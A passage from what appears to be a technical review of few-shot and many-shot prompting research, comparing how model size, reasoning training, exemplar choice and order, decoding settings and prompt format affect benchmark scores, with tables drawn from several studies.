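The most informative comparison of model sizes and exemplar counts comes from O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*. They took calculations from GSM8K and changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. Under one rule, every result is 5 too high, so 123 + 10 = 138. Other rules reverse the digits of each number or swap the meanings of symbols such as + and ×. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step about the test question, but the exemplars showed only altered calculations and their results, so the model had no reasoning to imitate.

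Each model answered five sets of 405 questions. The last column shows how far the eight-exemplar score fell short of the best score in the table.

| Model | 0 | 8 | 64 | 512 | Shortfall at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.0% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% | 9.6 |
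| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.7% | 33.0% | 45.2% | 49.3% | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.7% | 42.3% | 51.2% | 57.6% | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 13.9 |

About 20% of the questions have the same answer under ordinary arithmetic, so a zero-shot score near 20% means that the model hasn't applied the new rule. Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed near 20% regardless of the number of exemplars. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored even lower because many of its answers were unreadable (64% with no exemplars and 22% with 32). Its score rose slightly with more exemplars, mostly because more of its answers were readable.

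The shortfall at eight exemplars grew from 2 points at 3 billion parameters to 16 points at 14 billion. With eight exemplars, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B appeared equally good at this task, but with 512 the 7B model led by almost 8 points. GPT-5 solved 73% of the questions with eight exemplars, so the shortfall can't be due mainly to a lack of information in the prompt.

But the shortfall doesn't keep growing with size. It was smaller for Qwen2.5 72B than for the 14B and 32B models, and the 72B model scored below the 32B model. O'Brien and colleagues found that scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano rose steadily and levelled off at around 32 exemplars, although GPT-5 still gained almost 4 points between 64 and 512. GPT-5 gained far more from its first eight exemplars than any Qwen model did, but after those it had less left to gain than Qwen2.5 14B.

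These gains reflect both learning a rule and applying it. O'Brien and colleagues separated the two by stating the rule in the prompt. With the rule and no exemplars, Qwen2.5 7B scored 63.5% and Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7%, both much higher than their scores with 512 exemplars and no rule. Adding 512 exemplars to the stated rule raised the 7B model's score by 8.7 points but the 72B model's by only 0.1. GPT-5 gained 12.7 points, while the 0.5B and 1.5B models each lost 3.4.

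So the rule was most of what the Qwen models lacked, and once they had it, the gain from exemplars no longer grew steadily with size. Testing with eight exemplars underestimates how well models infer rules from examples, especially mid-sized and large models. A tester who only wants to know whether a model can do altered arithmetic would do better to state the rule.

Larger models can also make better use of explanations without exemplars. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models written descriptions of the rules and strategies of games such as checkers and poker. The descriptions lowered the 1.5B model's win rate in every game and raised the 14B and 32B models' win rates in most. Each win rate is very rough because the models played only 20 matches per game, but the overall pattern suggests that larger models do better partly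 because they make better use of information in a prompt, whatever its form.

### When the model already knows the task

Small models often gain more from exemplars than large models do on familiar tasks. Ovcharov (*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, 2026) asked models to sort Ukrainian news texts into seven topics and court decisions into seven outcomes. The models gave only a label, and Qwen3's thinking mode was off.

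| Model | News, no exemplars | News, exemplars | Court, no exemplars | Court, exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | 73.0% | 24.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0% | 75.0% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8% | 72.5% | 38.8% | 40.3% |

On news, the 32B model led the 8B model by 22 points without exemplars, but adding exemplars eliminated that lead. A zero-shot test would have badly underestimated the smaller model. The 8B model also gained the most on court decisions, but its gain exceeded the 32B model's by only 8 points, compared with 23 on news. The court result is less certain because, with about 200 questions behind each score, chance alone can shift the difference between two gains by as much as 14 points.

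Some of the improvement on news may come from exemplars showing the model the answer format. Mistral 7B scored 54.4% with exemplars and 6.9% without them. The lower score is about half of what guessing among seven topics would give, so without exemplars the model probably wasn't answering with the required labels.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested more exemplar counts on sorting English news articles into four categories. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a category's articles that the model finds with the share of its answers naming that category that are correct. The models could write at most 20 tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

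| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

With one exemplar, Llama 3.1 8B came close to the zero-shot scores of the larger models, which did best with no exemplars. Part of the larger models' decline may come from the choice of exemplars. With fewer than four, at least one category has no exemplar, which might discourage a model from choosing that category. With eight exemplars, Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to its own zero-shot score, so a standard eight-exemplar test would make even the small model look weak.

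Large models sometimes gain little from exemplars because they already score close to 100% without them. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), most models with at least 30 billion parameters identified colours and shapes in ordinary pictures over 95% of the time without exemplars, so sixteen exemplars could add at most five points. But Qwen3-VL 32B scored 86.9% on a harder set of ordinary pictures, and exemplars did not make up the other 13 points. Exemplars helped more with altered pictures that contradicted the patterns the models had learned in training, and in most families the larger models benefited more.

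The two explanations therefore seem to apply to different tasks. Larger models tend to gain more from exemplars that contain a rule that is new to them or contradicts their training, and to need exemplars less when the question already makes the task clear. GSM8K problems are familiar to current instruction-tuned models, which suggests that eight exemplars are unlikely to hide much of what the large ones can do. But nearly all of this evidence comes from exemplars without written reasoning, so it applies only indirectly to chain-of-thought prompting.

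### When a fixed count is too high

The number of exemplars can also be too high for a small model. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven models up to 160 exemplars of software requirements, chosen because they shared distinctive words with the test sentence. The models had to label each requirement, without reasoning, as functional (what the software does) or non-functional (how well it must do it). In a harder version, they also had to name the kind of non-functional requirement, such as security or performance.

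On the larger of the two datasets, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o peaked at about 5 to 20 exemplars and then slowly declined. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached a plateau, and Mistral 7B kept improving.

Size mattered more in the harder version. Both small Llama models and Gemma 3 4B got sharply worse with more exemplars, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not drop significantly. DeepSeek-V3 still improved notably between 120 and 160 exemplars. Testing every model with 160 exemplars would therefore suit DeepSeek-V3 but underestimate most of the small models.

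Tang and colleagues suggest that 8 billion parameters may be a threshold for using exemplars effectively. This is doubtful, because Mistral 7B is below the threshold and improved consistently on the larger dataset, while Llama 3.1 8B is at the threshold and declined sharply on the harder task. The results also depend on how the tester chooses the number of exemplars. With the best number for each model, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 both reached an F1 score of 0.95 on the two-way task, while Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.48.

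Other comparisons don't show a threshold either. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tests how well models follow very simple instructions with no exemplars and with three. Within the Qwen family, the 1.5B, 3B, 32B and 72B models gained from exemplars, but the 0.5B, 7B and 14B models did not. Ou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B did best on most tasks with 256 to 512 exemplars, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B did better on one science quiz with 256 than with 512.

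### A formula for training compute and prompt length

If the effect of size were regular, a formula could correct few-shot scores for it. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, propose one that uses training compute C, the amount of calculation that went into training, in place of model size. For a prompt of n tokens that fits in the context window, it gives the accuracy as

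P(C, n) = [1 − exp(−a(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−b(n/n₀)^β)]

The first bracket rises towards 1 as training compute grows, and the second does so as the prompt gets longer. Montgomery and colleagues fitted the constants a, b, C₀, n₀, α and β to each type of task. They used versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B with up to 511 exemplars. Their arithmetic problems came from GSM8K, MATH and two similar datasets, and the formula was off by only 1 percentage point on average.

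With the fitted constants for arithmetic, the first bracket is about 17% larger for the 13B model than for the 7B one. Because the formula multiplies the brackets, any gain from a longer prompt is larger by the same proportion, but both models reach the same fraction of their ceilings at any given prompt length. Under this formula, using few exemplars lowers the larger model's score by more points but can never change the ranking.

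Montgomery and colleagues chose this form in advance, reasoning that a longer prompt helps only if the model can use it. Two model sizes are too few to test that choice well. They also tried the formula on five other models, and its errors on arithmetic were below 7 points. An error near that size is large for Gemma 2 2B, which scored 6.6 points above its predicted accuracy, because the formula can't predict more than about 10% for that model. The formula also implies that accuracy approaches zero as the prompt gets very short, which is clearly wrong for a model like Qwen3 4B that solves hard problems without exemplars.

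### What parameter count leaves out

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, so a difference in their results may have little to do with size. Wei and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that model scale often varies with training compute.

Training data is probably the biggest complication. Tang and colleagues list GPT-3.5 Turbo with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which are the published figures for GPT-3. They list Llama 3.1 8B with 15 trillion tokens. By the common estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, Llama 3.1 8B was trained with more than twice as much compute as the 175-billion-parameter model, despite having less than a twentieth of the parameters. *Large Language Models* gives the older example of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which used about the same training compute as Gopher and outperformed it with a quarter of the parameters.

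Small models can also inherit abilities from large ones. Dikaios and colleagues describe how Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and then training the result to imitate the 8B and 70B models. Comparing the 3B and 8B models therefore doesn't show how size alone would affect two separately trained models.

A model's release date affects what it knows. GPT-4o did poorly on Tang's harder task, with an F1 score of 0.76 on labels based on an old industry standard. When the researchers relabelled the data to match the current standard, GPT-4o scored about 0.90 and came first. They attribute the improvement to its more recent training data, but they also cut the number of categories from 12 to 9, which would make the task easier.

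Specialised training can matter as much as size. In the altered arithmetic tests, Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7% with 64 exemplars, while its mathematics version scored 20.4%, a difference of 14.3 points. The ordinary 7B and 14B models differed by 10.5 points.

For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear whether size should mean total parameters or the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Dwivedi and Soni list Llama 4 Scout at 17 billion parameters, the number it uses per token, but it has about 109 billion in total. Scout is the middle of their three Llama models by parameters per token and the largest by total parameters, so any trend with size depends on which count is used.

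Testers may also run large models differently from small ones. Ovcharov compressed Llama 3.3 70B to four bits per parameter and found that exemplars slightly lowered its accuracy, but can't say whether the compression caused the drop.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

*Context Scaling* (2026) calls for measuring the value of additional context while keeping other budgets matched. For exemplars, this would mean training several base models that differ only in size, with the same architecture and mix of training text.

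A larger model needs more compute to process the same text, so models of different sizes cannot be matched on both training text and compute. Llama 2 7B and 13B were both trained on 2 trillion tokens, but the 13B model used about twice the compute. With the same compute as the 7B model, it would have seen only about half as much text. A good study would train one set of models on equal text and another with equal compute. If larger models gained more from exemplars in both sets, size itself would be the likely cause.

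Every model should then get the same exemplars with the same written reasoning. The number of exemplars should range from zero to well past the point where scores stop rising. Each score should be an average over several sets of exemplars, and the scoring program should accept any reasonable answer format.

The test also needs enough questions. Comparing how much two models gain between 8 and 64 exemplars requires four scores, each with its own chance error. At 50% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the difference between the two gains could be off by more than 5 percentage points if the errors were independent. Using the same questions for all four scores should reduce this error, and using more questions would reduce it further.

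## Many exemplars with written reasoning, and models trained to reason

Most tests with dozens or hundreds of exemplars include only an answer in each one. Exemplars with written reasoning are much longer, and they could affect a model differently because it has to follow a method, not just a label or a rule. Reasoning models have already learned to write long chains of thought, so short worked solutions might not help them and might even interfere.

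### Up to 128 worked solutions

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung and colleagues gave eight models up to 128 exemplars. Four were ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 14B), and four were trained to reason (Qwen3 8B and 14B, QwQ 32B, and DeepSeek-R1, which the paper lists at 685 billion parameters). The classification tasks included sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types of request. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, several topics from MATH, and DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels. The exemplars for the reasoning tasks contained the solutions supplied with each dataset. A geometry exemplar was about 30 times as long as a banking one, so the counts stop at 128.

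As exemplars were added, the models not trained to reason got steadily better at classification, but their accuracy on reasoning tasks was unstable and often fell. Even Llama 3.3 70B got worse at mathematics, so small model size doesn't fully explain the problem. Among the models trained to reason, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently, and the Qwen3 models improved almost throughout. Chung and colleagues conclude that models seem to need training to reason, or the long thinking that comes with it, to benefit from many worked solutions.

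Classification doesn't always improve steadily with more exemplars either. Dwivedi and Soni found that Llama 3.3 70B classified news most accurately with no exemplars, even after they fixed errors in the program that read its labels, which had made the model look much less accurate than it was.

The split between the two kinds of model is also less clear in percentages than in the plots. For the ordinary models, the plots rescale each curve to the same average and spread, so a one-point fluctuation can look as large as a twenty-point rise. The table gives actual accuracy with the datasets' own solutions. The first four rows are averages over five random orders of the exemplars, and the others come from a single order.

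| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | Most exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 23.6% | 22.2% | 26.0% | 32.8% (90) |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 58.4% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 57.4% (90) |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 83.5% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 86.9% (128) |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.3% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 91.2% (128) |
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% (128) |
| Qwen3 14B, detective stories | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% (128) |
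| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% (128) |
| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% (128) |

Qwen3 14B gained almost 7 points on geometry between 16 and 128 exemplars. The whole gain came after 64, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that more exemplars didn't help. But Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model, gained 9 points, while GPT-5.2, a reasoning model and the newest in the table, gained nothing on geometry. The detective-story percentages are consistent with a test of only 154 questions, so both the fall for Qwen3 14B and the rise for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

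All of these comparisons start at 16 exemplars. They show that a 16-exemplar score can be several points too low, but not whether prompting with 128 exemplars gives a higher score than prompting with none.

### What the extra exemplars contribute

Chung and colleagues tested whether the Qwen3 models were using the reasoning in the exemplars. They kept every question and answer but replaced all the solutions with the solution to the first question. A model could still learn from these prompts what geometry questions and answers look like, but almost nothing about how to get from a question to its answer.

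| Model | Solutions in the exemplars | 16 | 128 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Correct for each question | 57.6% | 67.0% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Same solution every time | 57.6% | 65.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Correct for each question | 66.2% | 73.1% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | Same solution every time | 67.0% | 70.6% | 3.5 |

They treat the lower scores at 128 exemplars as direct evidence that the models learn procedures from exemplars. I think the numbers support a weaker conclusion. With the mismatched solutions, the 8B model kept almost nine-tenths of its gain and the 14B model kept half. MATH has 479 geometry test problems, so the differences at 128 exemplars are 6 and 12 problems, which could be chance.

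Some of the remaining gain may come from answer format. GPT-5.2's geometry scores of about 75% look too low, given that the older DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 without exemplars. Chung and colleagues required the extracted answer to match the reference exactly, so an equivalent expression written differently could count as wrong. More exemplars show a model more of the answer key's notation, such as the format of fractions and roots.

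In another test, the Qwen3 models had all 128 exemplars but ran with thinking mode off. Accuracy on geometry fell from 73.1% to 65.8% for the 14B model and from 67.0% to 62.6% for the 8B model. Accuracy on number theory fell by 3 to 5 points. On detective stories, it fell by 2.6 points for the 8B model and did not fall for the 14B model.

This shows that thinking helps with mathematics, but it would probably help without exemplars too. To show that a model needs thinking to learn from exemplars, one would have to compare the gain from 16 to 128 exemplars with thinking on and off. More suggestively, Qwen3 14B wrote 24% fewer thinking tokens on geometry with 128 exemplars than with 16, while getting more answers right. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025), which tests how well models trace simple programs step by step, found a similar reduction in thinking tokens. On short traces, a 70-billion-parameter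 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output used 1,820 thinking tokens with 4 exemplars and 1,290 with 32.

### Solutions in the model's own words

The datasets' solutions may be hard for some models to use. Chung and colleagues had models write their own solutions to the training questions and used those as exemplars. For Llama 3.1 8B, they kept only solutions that ended in a wrong answer. With 16 of these, the model scored 35.6% on geometry, 12 points more than with 16 correct solutions from the dataset.

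Llama's accuracy stayed at about 36% from 16 exemplars to 90 when the exemplars used its own wrong solutions. Its 9-point gain with the dataset's solutions, shown in the table above, therefore looks more like a recovery from a bad prompt than learning. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy also stayed roughly flat with its own wrong solutions, at 59 to 61%.

The reasoning models did better with more self-written exemplars. On number theory, Qwen3 14B rose from 89.3% with 16 exemplars to 94.4% with 128. Qwen3 8B rose from 83.6% to 91.1% with 64 exemplars, then fell to 88.5% with 128. This is probably the best evidence that reasoning models and ordinary models respond differently, although the ordinary models were tested on geometry and the reasoning models on number theory.

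Solutions from a stronger model are not a reliable substitute for a model's own. Qwen3 8B did better with solutions by Qwen3 14B than with its own when it had 16 or 32 exemplars, but worse when it had 64 or 128. At 128, it scored 81.2% with the stronger model's solutions, over 7 points lower than with its own.

### Why similar questions can mislead

Chung and colleagues also chose exemplars by how similar their questions were to the test question. They compared the most similar exemplars with the least similar ones and with the original, unselected set. To measure similarity, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

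The similar questions worked best on banking messages, as one would expect, since a nearly identical message usually has the same label. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, the similar questions did worse than either the least similar ones or the unselected set for both kinds of model.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. In the test problem, a right triangle has shorter sides of 60 and 80, and a line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees, dividing it into two pieces. The model has to find the length of one piece. The retrieved problem also has right triangles and an unknown length, and its diagram is written in the same drawing code. But its triangles have 60-degree angles, so each step halves a length. A model that copies this halving step gets the test problem wrong.

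Length could be another factor, as it was for the retrieved exemplars in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*.

### The order of the exemplars

Chung and colleagues put the same exemplars in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. It varied little on classification, but on reasoning tasks the variation grew with the number of exemplars, for both Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 14B.

The effect of exemplar order depends heavily on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B with 32 geometry exemplars, the standard deviation across orders was 8 points, so two random orders would typically give scores about 9 points apart. For Qwen3 14B on number theory, it was below 1 point at every number of exemplars. Whether the standard deviation grows with more exemplars is less certain than its size, because an estimate from five orders can easily be off by a third. In a repeat with new exemplars, it roughly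 doubled between 16 and 90 exemplars for Qwen2.5 14B but did not trend upward for Qwen3 14B.

Chung and colleagues suggest that a good order moves gradually from one kind of problem to the next, as a textbook does. They turn each exemplar into a point eᵢ with an embedding model, so that an ordered list becomes a path. The angle by which the path turns at exemplar i is

θᵢ = arccos[ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (|eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁| × |eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ|) ]

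An angle of 0° means the path goes straight, and 180° means it doubles back. The path's total curvature is the sum of these angles. Across random orders of 128 exemplars, accuracy and curvature had a correlation of −0.55, so smoother orders tended to score higher.

Curvilinear Demonstration Selection searches for a smooth order of exemplars. There are too many possible orders of 128 exemplars to check them all, so the method treats the task like planning a short route through many cities. It tries to minimise the distance between consecutive exemplars plus an estimate of how sharply the path turns. It builds a tour by visiting near neighbours, improves it by reversing stretches, and cuts it at the longest link. This takes under a minute and needs no test answers.

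The largest gain was 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 exemplars. As a control, the researchers built orders that kept similar exemplars close together but had sharp turns. The smooth order scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.7 points, which is good evidence that order matters.

However, the gains over the original order nearly vanished at 128 exemplars, where the smooth order changed scores on geometry and number theory by less than a point. This is odd, because if order matters more as exemplars are added, a good order should have helped most there.

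### DeepSeek's advice against exemplars

DeepSeek's experience with R1 seems to contradict the improvement that Chung and colleagues measured. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that "few-shot prompting consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. It gives no scores or exemplar counts with this statement. Elsewhere it says more cautiously that DeepSeek removed the exemplars from three benchmarks because their reasoning "may hurt" R1. DeepSeek kept three exemplars for DROP, a reading test, on which R1 scored 92.2, slightly above the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3.

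In the journal version of the work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect harm. They argue that exemplars written by people limit a model's performance by tying it to human ways of reasoning. They trained a precursor, R1-Zero, with rewards that depended on correct answers, and did not constrain how it reasoned. During training, its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses got much longer. A four-line solution in the prompt could lead such a model to give shorter answers again.

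Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether better exemplars would solve this problem. For each test question, they chose the most similar questions from a collection of 114,000 and used DeepSeek-R1's long solutions to them as exemplars. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models on R1's output. One exemplar lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three exemplars lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%. Every model got worse, including the distilled models, which had been trained on this style of reasoning.

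The models often copied steps that didn't apply. In one case, both the exemplar and the test question involved the digits 1 to 8. The exemplar's solution split them into two groups that each added up to about 18, and the model assumed the same split in a problem about divisibility by 22. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers let a model reason with the exemplar in view, then removed the exemplar before the model answered. Accuracy rose above the level without exemplars when the model first wrote down what it could learn from the exemplar, then solved the problem without seeing the exemplar. With this method, the 7B distilled model scored 48.0%, compared with 42.0% without exemplars.

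These results conflict less with those of Chung and colleagues than they seem to. Wang and colleagues used only one to three exemplars, whereas the rises in the table above occur between 16 and 128. They also chose exemplars by similarity, which Chung and colleagues found works badly for mathematics. Both could be right if accuracy drops with the first few exemplars and recovers with many. R1's solutions are also very long, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 can produce nonsensical text when its input or reasoning gets too long.

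### Distilled models that gained from exemplars

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested five distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, along with two reasoning models from other developers, on six mathematics benchmarks. They gave each model the question alone, with the phrase "Let's think step by step", and with five exemplars. One of the two kinds of prompting beat the question alone in 72% of comparisons. The table covers the distilled models on three of the benchmarks.

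| Distilled model | GSM8K, none | GSM8K, 5 | MATH, none | MATH, 5 | AIME 2024, none | AIME 2024, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (Qwen) | 5.7% | 31.3% | 14.4% | 55.4% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 7B (Qwen) | 35.7% | 81.1% | 29.4% | 67.2% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 8B (Llama) | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.3% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| 14B (Qwen) | 82.9% | 89.8% | 35.3% | 72.1% | 6.7% | 33.0% |
| 32B (Qwen) | 82.7% | 83.2% | 42.3% | 79.0% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

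The scores without exemplars are too low to be believable, so these numbers are not good evidence that testing without exemplars greatly underestimates most reasoning models. The 1.5B model solved 6% of grade-school word problems, and the 14B model solved 2 of 30 AIME problems. Wang and colleagues tested the 7B and 14B models on the following year's AIME, also without exemplars, and measured 42.0% and 50.0%. The two exams differ and are short, so the comparison is rough, but that can't explain a gap of 35 to 43 points.

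Even the best results with exemplars are lower than those scores. When Ge and colleagues tried zero to five exemplars on AIME 2024, the 7B model reached at most 23.3% and the 14B model 36.7%. The exemplars seem to have partly compensated for a separate problem with the test.

### Why the scores without exemplars were so low

The token limit may have lowered some GSM8K scores, but it can't fully explain the low scores. Ge and colleagues allowed 2,048 new tokens on GSM8K and two other easy benchmarks, which could cut off a model that thinks at length. On AIME, however, they allowed 32,768, the same as DeepSeek, and the scores were low there too.

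Greedy decoding is a better candidate. DeepSeek avoids it for models with long outputs because it makes them repeat themselves, and samples at a temperature of 0.6 instead. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the repetition on AIME problems, counting a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) at least 20 times. At temperature zero, 76% of responses from the 1.5B distilled Qwen model looped, as did 37% of those from the 32B model. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

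They explain loops with a simple mechanism. Suppose that in the training text, the next step makes progress 80% of the time and restates something 20% of the time. If the model can't tell which of ten possible steps is the right one, it gives each of them 8%. Restating, at 20%, is then the most probable single step, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Sampling would choose one of the other steps most of the time.

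Loops don't explain all of the 32B model's errors either. If 37% of its answers loop and all of those are wrong, it could still score up to 63% on AIME, but it scored 10% in the test by Ge and colleagues.

The prompt format may account for much of the rest. DeepSeek's training examples place the reasoning between special markers after the user's question. But Ge and colleagues gave the distilled Qwen models the word "Question:", the problem, and then "Answer:", which can lead a model to answer immediately. On MATH, many responses to this prompt contained fewer than 30 thinking tokens.

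The Llama-based models received different labels, "User:" and "Assistant:", which look more like a conversation. Marco-o1, one of the two models from other developers, got "User:" and "Content:". The four models with "Question:" and "Answer:" improved with five exemplars on all six benchmarks (24 of 24 comparisons). The three with "User:" improved in 9 of 18 comparisons, and all three got worse on GSM8K. Exemplars therefore helped most reliably where the plain prompt was least like a conversation, but this doesn't prove that the labels caused the difference, because most of these models also differ in how their developers made them.

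Another clue is that much of the improvement didn't require exemplars, as we would expect if the models only needed to be prompted to start reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" after "Answer:" raised the 1.5B model's score on GSM8K from 5.7% to 32.8%, slightly more than exemplars did. On MATH, it raised the 32B model's score from 42.3% to 75.6%, compared with 79.0% with exemplars. On AIME, however, the phrase raised the 32B model's score only from 10.0% to 13.3%, far below the 43.3% it reached with exemplars.

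Answer extraction could also have contributed. The exemplars end with "The answer is", and Ge and colleagues used that phrase and a few others to find where the thinking stops. If they also used these phrases for scoring, they would have missed correct answers that models worded differently. Checking how often this happened would require the raw outputs.

### Is overthinking the explanation?

Ge and colleagues attribute the low scores to overthinking. They counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check" and found an average of 838 per AIME problem for the 1.5B model and 414 for the 32B model. With five exemplars, the 32B model's average fell to 2.6, and its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. They argue that the models have learned to check their work too often and that exemplars reduce this checking.

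An average of 414 reflections is more likely to come from loops than from excessive checking. A model that repeats a 40-token passage containing one "wait" until it reaches 32,768 tokens produces about 819 of them, so the average would exceed 400 if only half the answers did this. In a case that Ge and colleagues print in detail, the 32B model solved an AIME problem without exemplars in 1,088 thinking tokens, too few for hundreds of reflections. Reasoning models do sometimes think for too long, however. DeepSeek acknowledges this for easy questions, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* finds that R1's accuracy on a problem declines beyond a certain length of reasoning.

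Their own data also allow a direct test of this explanation. "Let's think step by step" cut the 32B model's reflections almost as much as exemplars did, to 7.8 per problem, but accuracy reached only 13.3%. For the 14B model, the phrase cut reflections to 8.8 per problem, compared with 63.8 with exemplars, but accuracy was again 13.3%, compared with 33.0% with exemplars. If too much reflection had been the main problem, the phrase should have helped about as much as the exemplars did.

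They also compared attention in the distilled 8B Llama model with attention in the model it came from, and found that the distilled model attends more to words like "Wait". However, this was the distilled model that reflected least on AIME without exemplars (60 times per problem) and that lost accuracy there when given exemplars, so we can't learn much from this comparison about why the Qwen models gained.

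Exemplars may even have made the models think too little. On MATH, most correct answers with exemplars used around 100 thinking tokens, about the length of a textbook solution, and Ge and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the exemplars. That length is enough for many school problems but may be too short for AIME, which would explain why the AIME scores with exemplars stayed below the 42.0% and 50.0% that other researchers measured without them.

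### Is one exemplar best?

Ge and colleagues also report that a single exemplar works best. These are their AIME 2024 scores:

| Exemplars | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 23.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 43.3% |

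One exemplar is best or tied for best in every column. But each score comes from one greedy answer to each of 30 problems, and the 32B model solved just 4 more problems with one exemplar than with five. If all four models received the same exemplar, the columns could agree because that exemplar was a good one. Trying several single exemplars would test this.

The 8B Llama model's drop on AIME from 36.7% to 23.3% also amounts to 4 problems, so it could be chance. Its 9-point drop on GSM8K is too large to be chance, because that test has over a thousand questions.

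### What developers advise

DeepSeek recommends prompting R1 without exemplars, stating the required format, and sampling at a temperature of 0.6. According to Wang and colleagues (2025), OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts in its guide for its reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues note that most developers of open reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to prevent loops. They consider this a stopgap because the smaller models still write longer responses than necessary.

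This is a sensible default, and the evidence supports it for small numbers of exemplars, but doesn't show that exemplars always lower a reasoning model's score. The Qwen3 results on number theory suggest that a large number of solutions in the model's own words can raise the score by 5 points or more, at least compared with 16 solutions.

None of these studies measured how a reasoning model's score changes as the number of exemplars rises from zero to 128 while giving the model its intended conversation format, its recommended temperature and enough tokens to finish. Until someone does this, a tester who reports a few-shot score for a reasoning model should also report its score without exemplars under the developer's recommended settings. If the score without exemplars is implausibly low, the tester should check the set-up before crediting the exemplars with the difference.

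## Model family, training data and exemplars that hold a model back

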